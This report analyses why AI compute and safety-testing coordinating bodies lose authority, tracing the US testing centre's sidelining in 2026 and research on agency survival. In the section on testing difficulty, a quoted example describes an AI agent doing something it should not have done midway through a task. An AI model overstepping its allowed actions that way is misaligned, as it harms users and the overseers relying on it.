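# Why coordinating bodies for AI compute and safety testing lose their authority, and which designs keep it

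## Coordinating bodies for AI compute and testing, and what lasting means

A *coordinating body* is a public body whose task is to align, supply or check the work of other departments that keep their own powers. Governments have long used such bodies for problems that involve many ministries, and several have recently set them up for artificial intelligence (AI). These AI bodies mainly share out compute and test frontier models before many departments come to depend on them. *Compute* is the processors, data centres and operating time used to train, run and test AI models. *Frontier models* are the most capable general AI models at a given time.

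Coordinators work alongside departments that are usually older and better funded, and that can often do the work themselves. Some of these are *services*, meaning armed or intelligence services with their own budget and chain of command, such as the US Army or the National Security Agency (NSA). Others are *sector regulators*, which regulate one field, such as medicines, aviation or finance. Coordinators have lost work to both, in some cases while the law that created the coordinator was still in force. The AI bodies are young and several have no founding law, so much of the evidence on how coordinators last comes from older cases in computing and testing.

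### Why pool compute and testing

The most powerful compute is scarce and expensive. Ellen Zegura, a senior official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, expects her agency to be "priced out" of the highest tier, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have broad access to the tier just below it. A department that buys its own machines must buy enough for its busiest weeks, so many sit idle the rest of the year. A shared pool evens out that demand, and a single large buyer bargains better with suppliers.

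Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, gives a different reason. He told colleagues in a debate that he fears advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The US answer so far is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies and offers them to researchers and students. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects with more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

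If twenty departments plan to use the same model, testing it centrally saves them from each running tests for the same dangers. Most of them will also lack the people to test it well, and testers need access that companies grant sparingly. The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models could do with fewer restrictions. Its agreements with companies also allow testing in classified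 settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

Testing is also technically difficult. Many models now work as agents, carrying out many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that checking the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way, such as an agent doing something it should not have done before correctly booking a flight. Evaluators have to examine the whole sequence, and there is no standard process for this yet.

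A central tester can then pass its results to others. MeriTalk reported that Obernolte described the centre's evaluations as a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". NIST's news listings also include an agreement between the centre and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement. Finding a flaw at that stage delays one buyer, while finding it later would leave many departments with a system to replace.

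### A ladder of powers

A body's *mandate* is the set of tasks that a law or order assigns to it. Its *authority* is its practical ability to make other bodies act, wait or answer. The two often differ, because a broad mandate can come with weak powers. The ladder below ranks those powers roughly by how hard they make it for another department to ignore the body.

1. *Advise.* The body makes recommendations and others may ignore them. A House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to establish the causes of major incidents and suggest remedies. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

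2. *Convene.* The body brings departments together and runs the meeting. In July 2025 the White House named the Chief AI Officer Council as the main venue for coordinating AI adoption across US agencies. MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator* found no public information on the council's functions or membership at the time, and President Trump had already cancelled the executive order behind it.

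3. *Publish.* The body puts its findings before the public, and a department that disregards them may have to explain itself. CAISSI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, among its news in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

4. *Certify budgets.* *Budget certification* is a power to declare another body's budget request adequate or inadequate before it goes forward. Suppose a transport ministry asks for money to buy an AI dispatch system and for nothing to test it. A coordinator with this power could mark the request inadequate, and the ministry would have to defend it with that mark attached.

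5. *Supply a shared resource.* The body controls something that others want, and can set terms for its use. NAIRR's computing time is an example.

6. *Hold a gate.* A *gate* is a legal rule that a decision cannot proceed until the coordinator has acted. The American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, would oblige developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

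7. *Decide.* The body settles the matter itself. The FRONTIER Act, another bill, would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sets out.

A *duty to respond* also strengthens the lower rungs. It gives a department a deadline to either accept a recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

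The order is approximate, since a body that owns the only suitable computers may have more influence than one whose budget certificates the finance ministry ignores. The US examples for the top two rungs are also still only bills. Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary access to models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The FRONTIER Act was still changing at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted then that the Act's Republican co-author had not signed on to a new version.

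### Three ways of losing

*Abolition* is the simplest case, in which the body ceases to exist. In July 2026 the UK's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which dated only from 2023, and moved its duties into a larger business department. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an Institute for Government estimate that each new department costs at least £15 million at the outset, and that lost productivity costs far more. Abolition is easy to track because it happens in public and on a known date.

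*Transfer of the mandate* moves a body's tasks elsewhere, though the body itself may survive. A government can do this explicitly or by giving a second body the same work. Some US officials thought the June 2026 order had done the latter to CAISSI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A body can also change hosts and keep its mandate. Burnham's reorganisation also moved the UK's AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and the institute kept its work. It may benefit from being closer to the prime minister.

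*Hollowing out* is the loss of staff, money, leadership or work while the founding law stays in force. It needs no vote and often has no clear starting date. NSF, a statutory agency, lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to federal workforce figures reported by FedScoop. Such losses are a sign of hollowing out but not proof, since the agency may still do its main work. Another sign is the lack of a permanent head, as at CAISI in November 2026, though CAISI has no founding law that could make it look intact.

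A coordinating body can lose much of its authority and still exist, as an invented case shows. A country passes a law to create a Model Testing Office, which must test any AI model that ministries plan to use and advise them on it. The law exempts defence through a *carve-out*, a clause that excludes named departments or uses from a coordinator's mandate. It also contains a *saving clause*, which bars the coordinator from reducing powers that departments already hold. For three years the ministries wait for the office's reports before they buy anything. Then the army opens its own laboratory, and the police start sending models there because they get results within a week. The medicines regulator cites the saving clause and runs its own tests. Because the office now receives fewer requests, the finance ministry cuts its staff from 80 to 12.

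Thirty years later, the law has not been amended. The office still has a director and issues an annual report, but no ministry has delayed a purchase because of it since the early years. This report uses *durability* to mean how long a body keeps both its mandate and its authority. By that measure the office lasted three years, perhaps four, though it would count as a success by age alone. A practical way to check a real coordinator is to ask when another department last acted, waited or gave an answer because of it.

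### The present bodies

A body is *statutory* if an act of the legislature created it or gave it its powers. An executive order or a minister's decision alone is not enough. The table applies that definition and the ladder to five bodies working today.

| Body | Task | Legal basis | Highest power held |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Tests frontier models; helps develop voluntary standards | Decision of the Commerce Secretary; not statutory | Publish |
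| AI Security Institute (UK) | Researches and tests the risks of advanced AI | Ministerial decision; not statutory | Publish |
| EU AI Office | Supervises providers of general-purpose AI models | European Commission decision; powers from the EU AI Act | Decide, through the Commission |
| EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EU) | Buys supercomputers and shares out time on them | EU Council regulation; statutory | Supply a shared resource |
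| National AI Research Resource (US) | Gives researchers computing, data and tools | NSF pilot programme; not statutory | Supply a shared resource |

Three of the five are not statutory: CAISSI, the UK institute and NAIRR. CAISSI's tasks come from a June 2025 press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre's current page lists nearly the same tasks but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and even its power to publish is uncertain. Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments, although its public assessment of GLM-5.2 covers a model released after that instruction.

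The UK institute's position also depends on ministers. A minister's 2025 letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus, and its move to the Cabinet Office appears as one line in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham has since asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies may well heed a prime minister's request, but it gives the institute no legal power over them.

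The EU AI Office is only partly statutory. The Commission created it by its own decision, but the powers it helps the Commission exercise come from the AI Act, a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council.

Congress could still change the American rows. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the testing centre into law, and 29 to 0 to do the same for NAIRR. The centre's bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the $10 million at most that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the bill's figure insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. A committee vote is an early step, and in September MeriTalk still described NAIRR as lacking permanent status. Enactment alone would not move the centre up the ladder. A broader draft law would also put the centre into statute, but the centre's guidelines and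 standards would remain voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### The case against a central body

Delay is the most common complaint. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, warned with other advisers that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. Their objection therefore applies to strict testing in general. Centralisation adds a queue, because if one small office must clear every model, each department waits behind all the others. A deadline after which models are cleared by default keeps the queue short, but lets some models go untested. Voluntary testing avoids much of this problem, but it cannot compel a developer that declines.

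A central body is also removed from the people who use its work. It can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but a hospital regulator knows better which errors harm patients. The same argument applies to compute. NSF is putting $100 million into regional AI hubs, where states, universities and companies pool their machines. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the launch that this would unlock compute on a scale that "no federal program" could reach alone. The hubs have not yet done so. But local partners have a clear reason to keep paying for machines that their own researchers use.

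The last objection is that a single body creates a single point of failure. If the only tester overlooks a flaw, every department that relies on it will miss the flaw too, whereas several tests of uneven quality might have caught it. A budget cut or political instruction at the centre also affects every department at once. Duplicate testing reduces these risks, but it is hard to staff when few people know how to do the work. Private evaluators can do some of it, but AI companies can limit their access or stop using them.

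These objections apply most strongly to a single body that does everything. They are weaker if a central body tests for dangers common to many uses, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and sector regulators test each particular use. CAISSI's mandate already tends toward this division. But for most models the general dangers are hard to separate from those of a particular use, and a regulator that must test the use anyway can easily argue for taking over the whole test.

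## How the US AI testing centre was bypassed, 2023–2026

CAISI still tests frontier models. During 2026, however, the White House and the security agencies took charge of deciding which models need review and how to act on test results. This did not require repealing a law, because the centre has never had a statutory basis.

### Creation and first renaming

The Biden administration created the centre within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover the other frontier developers or provide for public information about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

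In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the work changed little, and the centre kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead on assessments of models related to national security. A civilian centre therefore held much of the task that a presidential order would give to security agencies eleven months later. The plan was only a statement of policy, so a later order could override it.

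### April and May 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the position. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in an open dispute with the administration. A month earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

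At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. CNA relayed this account from the news site The Information, which relied on one unnamed senior Commerce official who spoke to it in October. If it is right, the Commerce Department had agreed to share control of the centre before any order required it.

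By early May, Cairncross's office was discussing its own framework, in which the Pentagon would lead the safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments, according to two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

The Commerce Department nevertheless announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so all five leading US developers now gave the centre voluntary access to their models before release. Cybersecurity Dive described the plan as the government's "most significant attempt yet" to get ahead of security threats from powerful models.

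Before the end of May the department removed the announcement from its website. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, people familiar with the matter said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order. The agreements seem to have survived. In July Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still named all five developers among the companies that worked with the centre.

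### Section 3 of the executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave the agencies 60 days to set up a way of reviewing frontier models. Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not name the testing centre.

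| Task in section 3 | Who leads or decides | Place of Commerce and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, War (through the NSA), Homeland Security (through CISA) | Consulted |
| Determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | Not on the consultation list |
| Design a voluntary framework with developers | The same three departments | Consulted |
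| Select "trusted partners" for early access | Developers and "the Federal Government" | No role specified |

The second row matters most for the centre. A *covered frontier model* is one whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold, and only covered models enter the review. Before deciding whether a model is covered, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War. Commerce has a say in how the tests are built, but the order gives it no role in this decision.

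The order does not give Commerce the decision, but it leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the threshold. A separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it, without naming the agency that answers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reads the order as giving the director both decisions. This is the more natural reading in practice, because the agency that sets a secret threshold is best placed to apply it.

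Everything in section 3 is voluntary for developers, as its last clause, on licensing, confirms. They may ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and help choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order requires only the agencies to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear. It adds that coverage could have gaps if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

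The order's text limits how far it displaces the centre. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so the order assigns nobody the centre's tests for biological and chemical risks. Section 5 also protects "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", but this saving clause is of little use to the centre, because its tasks come from the Commerce Secretary's decision. The NSA and the Treasury can rely on the clause because they act under statutes.

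Three days later, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing. The Wall Street Journal noted that the memorandum's passage on AI threats lists security officials but omits CAISI.

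The same story reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter. Internal testing continued. Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over testing. OpenAI lobbied on the centre's behalf and publicly asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Companies don't usually want their examiner strengthened. One possible reason is that developers already knew the centre's methods and staff, while security officials were more likely to judge a model risky and slow its release.

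### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Three decisions in the summer of 2026 show how much the centre's tests counted. They concerned Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Anthropic had to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, after the Commerce Department issued an order in June on national security grounds, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The restriction was temporary. The Congressional Research Service also refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order came from the centre's parent department, which used export controls, a legal power the centre does not have.

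The companies' published safety documents are a second piece of public evidence. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit the UK's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none, according to Transformer. The centre may still have found some and reported them privately, and officials had just told it not to publish.

The rest of this account comes from press reports that rely largely on unnamed sources. Transformer, in an article that argues for a stronger centre, describes the centre as "only peripherally involved" in all three cases. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The decision came out of a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles,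 the former AI adviser David Sacks and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as weighing in when the White House first responded to Mythos. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

There is much less evidence about GPT-5.6. The administration delayed the model and then approved it, and Transformer reports only that the centre again played a marginal role. No public document shows what the centre found or whether anyone waited for its results.

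The accounts of the Anthropic decision are consistent, but they come from participants in a struggle who had reasons to exaggerate their own part. The centre's results may have reached the decision-makers through Lutnick or the briefings and changed what they thought, but nobody has said so on the record. By the practical test of authority, the centre has no confirmed success in any of the three cases.

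### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft. The order requires the benchmarking, but not the framework, to be classified, and many observers had expected to read the framework. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day, three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

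Outsiders know about the framework only from people briefed at White House meetings. Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, only a few government employees may use a model, and secure systems log each person's access. Various administration officials carry out the review, rather than a single office.

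That last detail means the centre may still have a role. Transformer reported in July that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion, and Reuters wrote in October that the centre had a part in the framework but didn't say what. The centre may do much of the testing while others decide what the results mean, but outsiders can't tell without the framework's text.

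On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The first release was 132 pages from the White House science office, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost entirely redacted. The pages showed little more than that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

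Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and the legal authority for it. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its report links to the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that it came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

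One of the 30 records is a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, which covers classified national security information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The document may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it later.

People close to both parties have criticised the secrecy. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, called the decision disappointing in a quote published in the Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the same outlet that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". Both objections apply even if the tests themselves stay unpublished.

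### A new name and a new chain of command

Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

The centre's third name came in the autumn, after Trump directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026. By 12 October news reports were calling the centre CAISSI. The new name did not change its powers.

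A more consequential change came on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Wiles. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles on 6 November, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?*, so the force presumably reports to him instead of her.

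The force's authority is uncertain. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", MeriTalk reported. He could not say whether the role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, which both overlap with the centre's work.

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. On 8 November the Associated Press gave a less specific account, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff "recently were asked to informally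 report" to a White House office. The two accounts may describe one arrangement at different stages. Neither mentions a published order, and an informal reporting line leaves few records that Congress could later use to establish who instructed whom.

The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is slightly overstated, because the centre published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But that one report does not show that the centre is free to publish unwelcome findings about American models.

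The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, which is the appropriation from Congress. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is spread over two years. A third of the 2026 money is temporary. The Associated Press says the UK institute's budget is eight times the centre's and Transformer says it is almost six times, but both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

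Most recently, on 3 December, members of the task force met with the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and aimed to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Under the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), company staff, directors and private auditors do the work, and CAISSI has no role.

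### Two readings of the change

Supporters of the new arrangement have a reasonable case. The NSA knows from classified work how foreign states attack networks, and a civilian laboratory cannot easily judge whether a model's hacking skills add to what those states can already do. The subject also requires some secrecy, because a published hacking benchmark could guide attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that the secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

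Being near the president could also help the centre. Some people told the Associated Press that it might gain prominence and perhaps funding. The Anthropic case supports the prediction about prominence, since the people who shaped that decision had access to the president and the centre's director did not. The UK institute, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, shows that a tester without regulatory powers can gain influence this way. So far, the US centre has received no extra money.

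Critics fear that a centre under White House direction will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. No one has produced an example of an altered finding, but the halt in June shows that White House officials could stop publication with an instruction, and no law prevented them. In the fuller version of the Associated Press story, which América TeVé published in Spanish, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asks in the same story what role government tests still have if companies are encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire their own evaluators.

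The most detailed criticism of the order is Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen, no qualified outsider could notice. She also points out that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital network or power company cannot know whether it qualifies for early access.

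Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. The centres have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would examine. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

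Those contracts are also the weak point of the proposal. The research centres would be independent of AI companies, but their funding would come from the department that contains the NSA. They could catch technical errors in a benchmark, but would be less able to tell the department or the public that its threshold is wrong. The plan also gives NIST a task of its own, which would do more for the civilian side because published criteria would let a rejected applicant see which requirement it had failed.

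## What a founding statute protects, and what it does not

The House Science Committee's bill would give the US testing centre the founding law it lacks. Most political scientists who have measured the effect of such laws find that they considerably reduce a public body's risk of abolition. Their data show much less about whether the surviving bodies keep their work.

### How long agencies last

These studies rest on the *hazard rate*, the chance that a body ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. With a hazard of 2%, about two of every 100 bodies that exist in January will be gone by December. A *survival curve* plots the share of the original group that remains at each age. If the hazard is the same every year, the curve follows a simple formula:

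S(t) = exp(−ht)

Here S(t) is the share that survives after t years, h is the yearly hazard and exp is the exponential function. Real hazards vary with an agency's age and with politics, so researchers estimate them from when actual agencies began and ended.

The traditional view was that government agencies almost never end. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the bodies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. Later authors report this as 27 of 421, or 6%, and also as 15% of the bodies that existed in 1923. The 15% is more informative because the 421 include bodies founded after 1923, and the newest of these had barely had time to fail. Both figures miss many short-lived bodies, because they leave out any that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. According to Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency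 Termination*, Kaufman found no difference between statutory bodies and those created by executive action.

Lewis avoided the gap by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to identify 426 US agencies that began between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although his article gives 62%. He then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each feature of an agency or its political surroundings multiplies the hazard.

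Statutory agencies were about half as likely to end as other agencies. Abolishing them takes an act of Congress, and they more easily win support on the committees that control their powers and funding. The hazard of termination rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the president at the agency's creation. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies were most likely to end when one party held the presidency and Congress at their creation and the other party later held both.

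Lewis tested *insulation*, meaning design features that protect an agency from presidential control, in work published in 2003 rather than in that article. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) summarises that work. Agencies ran a significantly lower risk if they stood outside existing departments, had leaders on fixed terms and limited how many appointees could come from one party.

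Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of closure rises at first, peaks about five years after an agency starts work and then falls. Many scholars had assumed that agencies become steadily safer as they age and gather supporters. Carpenter and Lewis explain the pattern as learning, since politicians need time to discover whether an agency is disloyal or incompetent, and they wait for evidence because closing it is costly and hard to reverse. Agencies were also safer under divided government and, more surprisingly, when the deficit was high. Closure often costs money at first, because the government must pay severance and set up replacements. If the pattern holds for AI bodies, those founded in 2023 will be most exposed around 2028.

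Boin and colleagues tested how design affected the survival of 63 federal bodies founded between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. All began in an economic crisis under a Democratic president and Congress, which makes comparisons between them fairer. Sixteen still existed in 2007, but more than half had lasted no longer than 12 years.

| Feature at the start | Bodies with it | Average life with it (years) | Average life without it (years) |
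|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory origin | 25 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| Origin in an executive or departmental order | 8 | 8.5 | 31.3 |
| No other agency above it | 27 | 35.9 | 22.8 |
| Board or commission at its head | 30 | 33.7 | 23.6 |
| Place inside a cabinet department | 21 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Sunset clause | 11 | 21.6 | 29.8 |

These are simple averages, and the gap for executive orders may exaggerate the effect of a weak legal basis. Eight of the 63 were relief agencies, which averaged 8.1 years. If several of them also began by executive order, part of the gap exists because the emergency passed. Boin and colleagues conclude from their fuller analysis that design matters, but that its effects change over an organisation's life and the capacity to adapt may matter as much. A change of party explains little here, since a Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of the New Deal bodies that ended,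 compared with 45% in Lewis's data.

James and co-authors (2016) studied agency closures in the United Kingdom. According to PoliSciData, which summarises political science research, they found that ministers often close agencies their predecessors created, especially when the media are paying attention. They also found that good performance did not protect an agency from closure and that the replacements performed no better. A founding statute may offer less protection in Britain than in the United States, because a government with a secure majority in the Commons can usually repeal one. Such a majority resembles the unified control that doubled the hazard in Lewis's data.

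The evidence that statutes protect agencies is good but not conclusive. Lewis and Boin's team found the same pattern in two separate sets of agencies, while Kaufman did not find it in a sample that favoured long-lived bodies. None of them could assign statutes at random, and legislatures probably write laws for the bodies they value most, which would have had defenders anyway.

### Existing without the mandate

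A hypothetical example shows how far survival and durability can diverge. Suppose a country has 100 coordinating bodies, each with a 2% annual risk of abolition and an independent 5% annual risk of losing its mandate to another department. After ten years, exp(−0.02 × 10), or about 82%, still exist. A body that keeps its mandate must have escaped both risks, so the hazards add up to 7%, and the share falls to exp(−0.07 × 10), or about 50%. About 32 bodies therefore still exist but have lost their mandates to other departments.

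Suppose all 100 had started with a statute that halved the risk of abolition to 1%, roughly the effect Lewis found. About 90 would exist after ten years, but only 55 would still have their mandates, five more than without the statute. A law that instead left the abolition risk at 2% and halved the risk of losing the mandate would leave 64 with their mandates. In this example, protecting a body's tasks would help it more than protecting its existence.

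The example assumes that the two risks are independent, but in practice they are probably linked, since a hostile government may take away a body's work first and abolish the body later. The two losses would then fall more often on the same bodies, and somewhat more than half of all bodies would survive with their work intact. The number still working would be closer to the number still existing, but it would remain lower.

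Studies of agency survival mostly measure whether an agency still exists. Lewis counts an agency as surviving if it only changes its name or moves intact into a larger agency. By that rule, the US testing centre has survived continuously under three names, and its loss of influence in 2026 would not appear in the data. Boin and colleagues also count a body as surviving if it changes only its name and some of its functions. Lewis also excludes agencies that only advise, and many coordinating bodies do little else.

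The US Bureau of Mines is a real example of this problem. The government founded it in the early twentieth century to make mining safer. Boin and colleagues recount that in 1973 the government gave the same mission to a new agency, the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration. The bureau lasted until 1995, so counting abolitions adds 22 years to its recorded lifespan, although another agency was inspecting the mines during that time.

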